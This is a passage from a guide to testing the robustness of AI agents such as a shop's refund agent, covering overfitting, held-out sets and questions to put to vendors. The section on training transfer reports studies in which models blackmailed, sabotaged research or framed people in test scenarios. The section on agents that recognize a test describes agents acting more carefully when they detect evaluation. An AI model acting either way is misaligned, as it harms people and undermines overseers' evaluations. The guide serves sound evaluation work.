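| Old originals | Variants of old cases | Fresh originals | Variants of fresh cases | Likely explanation |
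|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 82% | 66% | Brittleness or harder variants |
| 82% | 66% | 72% | 66% | Ten points of overfitting, plus six of brittleness or added difficulty |
| 82% | 76% | 72% | 66% | Overfitting that the variants leave intact, or harder fresh cases |

In the last row, success drops by six points on both sets, so a team that compared only the drops would find no overfitting. An agent that has memorized "$80 to the card" could produce this pattern if all the variants are paraphrases. Using the comparison agent wouldn't reveal the problem either, since that method also detects only the overfitting that the variants disrupt. The team therefore also has to compare success on the old originals with success on the fresh ones.

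That comparison depends on how well the team matched the difficulty. Even Recht and colleagues, who copied the original procedure closely, ended up with slightly harder images. If staff or another agent also do ten points worse on the fresh originals in the last row, those cases are probably just harder. Comparing drops is less sensitive to difficulty, because harder fresh cases lower the scores on both the originals and their variants.

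Fresh cases can't be paired with old ones as closely as two agents' results on the same case can be paired with each other. With 50 old cases, 50 fresh ones and the standard deviations above, the standard error is the full 6.5 points, with no reduction from pairing.

### Repairing the cause

The team should fix the cause of the failures rather than patch the agent to pass the variant that revealed them. If the agent fails when a customer calls her blender a "smoothie maker", the quickest fix is to add a line to the prompt saying that a smoothie maker is a blender. The agent will then pass that variant, but it will have the same trouble with a customer who calls hers "the mixer thing". A better fix is to have the agent retrieve the customer's orders, compare her description with each item, and ask her which one she means if more than one fits.

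Some causes of a drop require no change to the agent. If the variants are invalid, the team repairs them. If a developer tried twenty prompts and kept the one that scored highest by luck, the prompt may be fine, and only the reported score needs to be lowered. If the agent copied an answer from an old support ticket, the team removes the ticket from the test database and reruns the test.

Jackson and Khan, of Canada's Vector Institute, use the term "test contamination trap" for what happens when a developer reads the test results and then makes targeted changes. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI agents, describes a safer method. Evaluators record what happened in each failed run and why. They try to fix the biggest sources of failure on a development set, then check whether the fixes also work on a separate test set.

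The team should test a repaired agent on kinds of variant that played no part in the repair. For the blender, these could include customers who misspell the product, describe its color or own two similar appliances. The team should choose these kinds before starting the repair, because afterward it will tend to pick ones that the repair obviously covers.

It should also rerun the base cases and unrelated variants, such as the 31-day delivery and the tool timeout, to look for new damage. *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a worked example from the software vendor Snowflake, uses invented data. In it, more detailed instructions fixed four targeted failures but broke the agent's document search in two other areas, while average correctness changed by only 0.024.

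### Whether training on variants carries over

A team that can train its model might generate thousands of variants and train on them. The agent will probably then succeed more often on new variants of the same kind. It is less certain to get better at handling other kinds of change, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained to handle five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks. On tasks not included in this training, its average robustness score was 70.1%, compared with 28.0% to 47.9% for existing models. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of change. The model scored 91.7% when the robot's own state changed and 96.3% when there were obstacles in its path, but only 20.8% when the camera's calibration changed. The training and the test apparently covered the same five kinds of change, so the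 experiment shows that robustness can carry over to new tasks but doesn't test whether it carries over to new kinds of change.

Kutasov and colleagues come closer to that question. Their evaluation put Claude in fictional situations where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated scenarios with a very similar structure, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

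Kutasov and colleagues then produced responses in which the model also discussed its values and ethics. Training on the best of these lowered the misbehavior rate on the evaluation to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios close to the evaluation did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated assessment. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

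Another training set was much less like the evaluation. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, but the model had no tools and faced no temptation itself. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the evaluation result as much as the 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the evaluation, and the resulting model did better on the separate assessment.

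The quality of the responses also mattered, so these results don't show that training works better the less it resembles the test. A model had reviewed every conversation in the advice set and rewritten the response to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no special training. Anthropic itself ran the separate assessment, using an older version of it.

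Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* adds two results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the evaluation, almost never resorted to blackmail in that evaluation, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a more controlled experiment, Anthropic added tool descriptions and varied instructions to some of its ordinary safety exercises. The exercises never required the tools, but the model still improved faster on the blackmail scenarios and similar tests.

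There is also some evidence that training on ordinary agent tasks transfers to other tasks. The model that Trinh and colleagues trained to ask questions about databases also asked better questions about code. A refund team that trains on variants should therefore mix many kinds, include the reason for each decision, and keep some kinds out of training entirely. An agent trained on hundreds of deliveries made 30 and 31 days ago may learn only those two numbers. The team could test it on a 14-day limit for electronics that was left out of training.

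### How variants wear out

Developers learn something about the test each time they see the results, and if they act on it, they can overfit without ever seeing a case. Even a hidden set, like the held-out cases in *AgentSWE*, loses its value if developers keep checking scores on it.

A worst-case calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the tester has 200 private cases, drawn independently at random, and runs each submitted version once on every case. Let m be the number of versions with which the developer could end up, depending on the tester's earlier answers. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the final version's score exceeds its true success rate by no more than

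√((ln m + ln 20) / (2 × 200)).

If the developer has had no earlier answers, m is 1 and the limit is 8.7 percentage points. If the tester has answered ten submissions with only "pass" or "fail", there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the limit rises to 15.8 points. If she has given the exact score each time, each answer has 201 possible values, and the limit is 37 points, which is too wide to be useful. Real developers inflate their scores far less than these limits allow, but the calculation is still a good reason for the tester to reveal no more than the developer needs. A list of failed cases reveals more than a score, and full records of the runs reveal the most.

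### Using and replacing test sets

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for a final evaluation. Evaluators don't look at the final items until tuning is finished. The paper calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

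The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for a small test of variants. If the refund team had 100 base cases and kept 25 for the final test, the standard error of the drop would be 35 / √25 = 7 points, giving an interval of about 14 points either way. The team should first decide how small a drop it needs to detect, set aside enough cases to detect it, and tune on the rest.

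A team that tests regularly could use three sets:

| Set | Who can see it | When the team uses it | When the team replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development variants | Everyone | As often as needed, to find and repair faults | It adds new ones as customers reveal new problems |
| Private set | Only the tester, who tells developers whether each kind of variant met its target | Before major releases | After a fixed number of uses, such as four |
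| Final set | Nobody who works on the agent | Once, on a frozen version | After that single use |

A base case and all its variants belong in the same set. If the original $80 blender case is in the development set and its 31-day variant is in the final set, the developers have already worked on most of the final case. The final set should also include kinds of variant that appear nowhere else.

When the tester retires a private set, she can add it to the development variants. She should first run the same frozen agent on the old and new sets, so that nobody mistakes a difference in difficulty for a change in the agent. Suppose the agent scores 75% on the old set and 68% on the new one. The new cases may be harder, or the developers may have fitted the agent to the old ones. If an untuned agent scores about the same on both sets, the seven-point difference probably comes from overfitting.

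Teams need to replace evaluation sets on a schedule because no single result shows that a set is no longer effective. In a talk reported in Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluations become ineffective fairly quickly. NIST is developing a shared alternative to the private sets that each team maintains. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program tests models on data their developers can't see in advance, beginning with models that interpret images and text. NIST plans to add tests in phases, up to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas.

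### Agents that recognize a test

An agent may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The International Network warns that cues in the input can change a model's behavior, and that a model may have detected them even if it never mentions a test. A refund agent might detect a test from the simulated customer's tidy sentences or a database with only forty orders, and check the policy more carefully than it would for a real customer.

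If an agent is more careful when it recognizes a test, variants in the same style as the originals won't reveal this, because they contain the same cues that it is being tested. The agent is equally careful with both, so its success rate doesn't drop. The team can look for the problem by replaying real requests, with personal details removed, in a full copy of the shop's database and comparing the results with those of a supervised trial on live customers. If the agent mentions a test in its written reasoning, the team should report how often.

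### Questions to ask about a robustness claim

Official guidance on reporting such results is still being developed. NIST published draft practices for automated evaluations in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists people who buy and deploy AI systems among those who can benefit from them. The Princeton researchers' comment on the draft recommends that evaluators repeat their runs, report how performance changes with wording and environment, and release transcripts.

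Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its refund agent "keeps 97% of its success across 500 variants". The shop could ask:

- What was the original success rate? Keeping 97% of a 40% rate leaves only 39%.
- How many base cases did the variants come from? With 20 base cases and a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the drop is about eight points, even with 500 variants.
- Which kinds of change did the vendor test, and what was the result for each? If most of the variants are paraphrases, the claim hardly covers missing facts or failed payments.
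- Who checked the variants, and how many did they reject? Zhu and colleagues found serious flaws in most of the well-known benchmarks they assessed, so a vendor's own test may well have some too.
- Had the developers seen these cases or their scores, and how many versions did they try? The International Network recommends keeping a record of the settings that evaluators tried and discarded, which would answer much of this.
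- How many times did each case run? The Princeton researchers advise against presenting a single run as evidence of reliable performance.
- Were there tests that went badly? The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has its researchers share negative results as well as positive ones.
- Can anyone outside the company check the result? Solaiman argues that trust in an evaluation depends partly on whether others can reproduce it, which requires enough access to the model.

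Ganhotra proposes that every published coding score come with an audit trail: the results of manual reviews, the unstated requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks, and a separate score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. The same rule would apply to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

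The shop also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the agent makes. The Princeton researchers examined the records of *τ-bench* runs and found that the most common violations across all models were financial, such as incorrect charges or refunds. They point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person reviews its work but not when it acts alone. If the shop plans to let the agent issue refunds without review, it should ask the vendor for the records of the failed runs and count how often the agent refunded the wrong amount.
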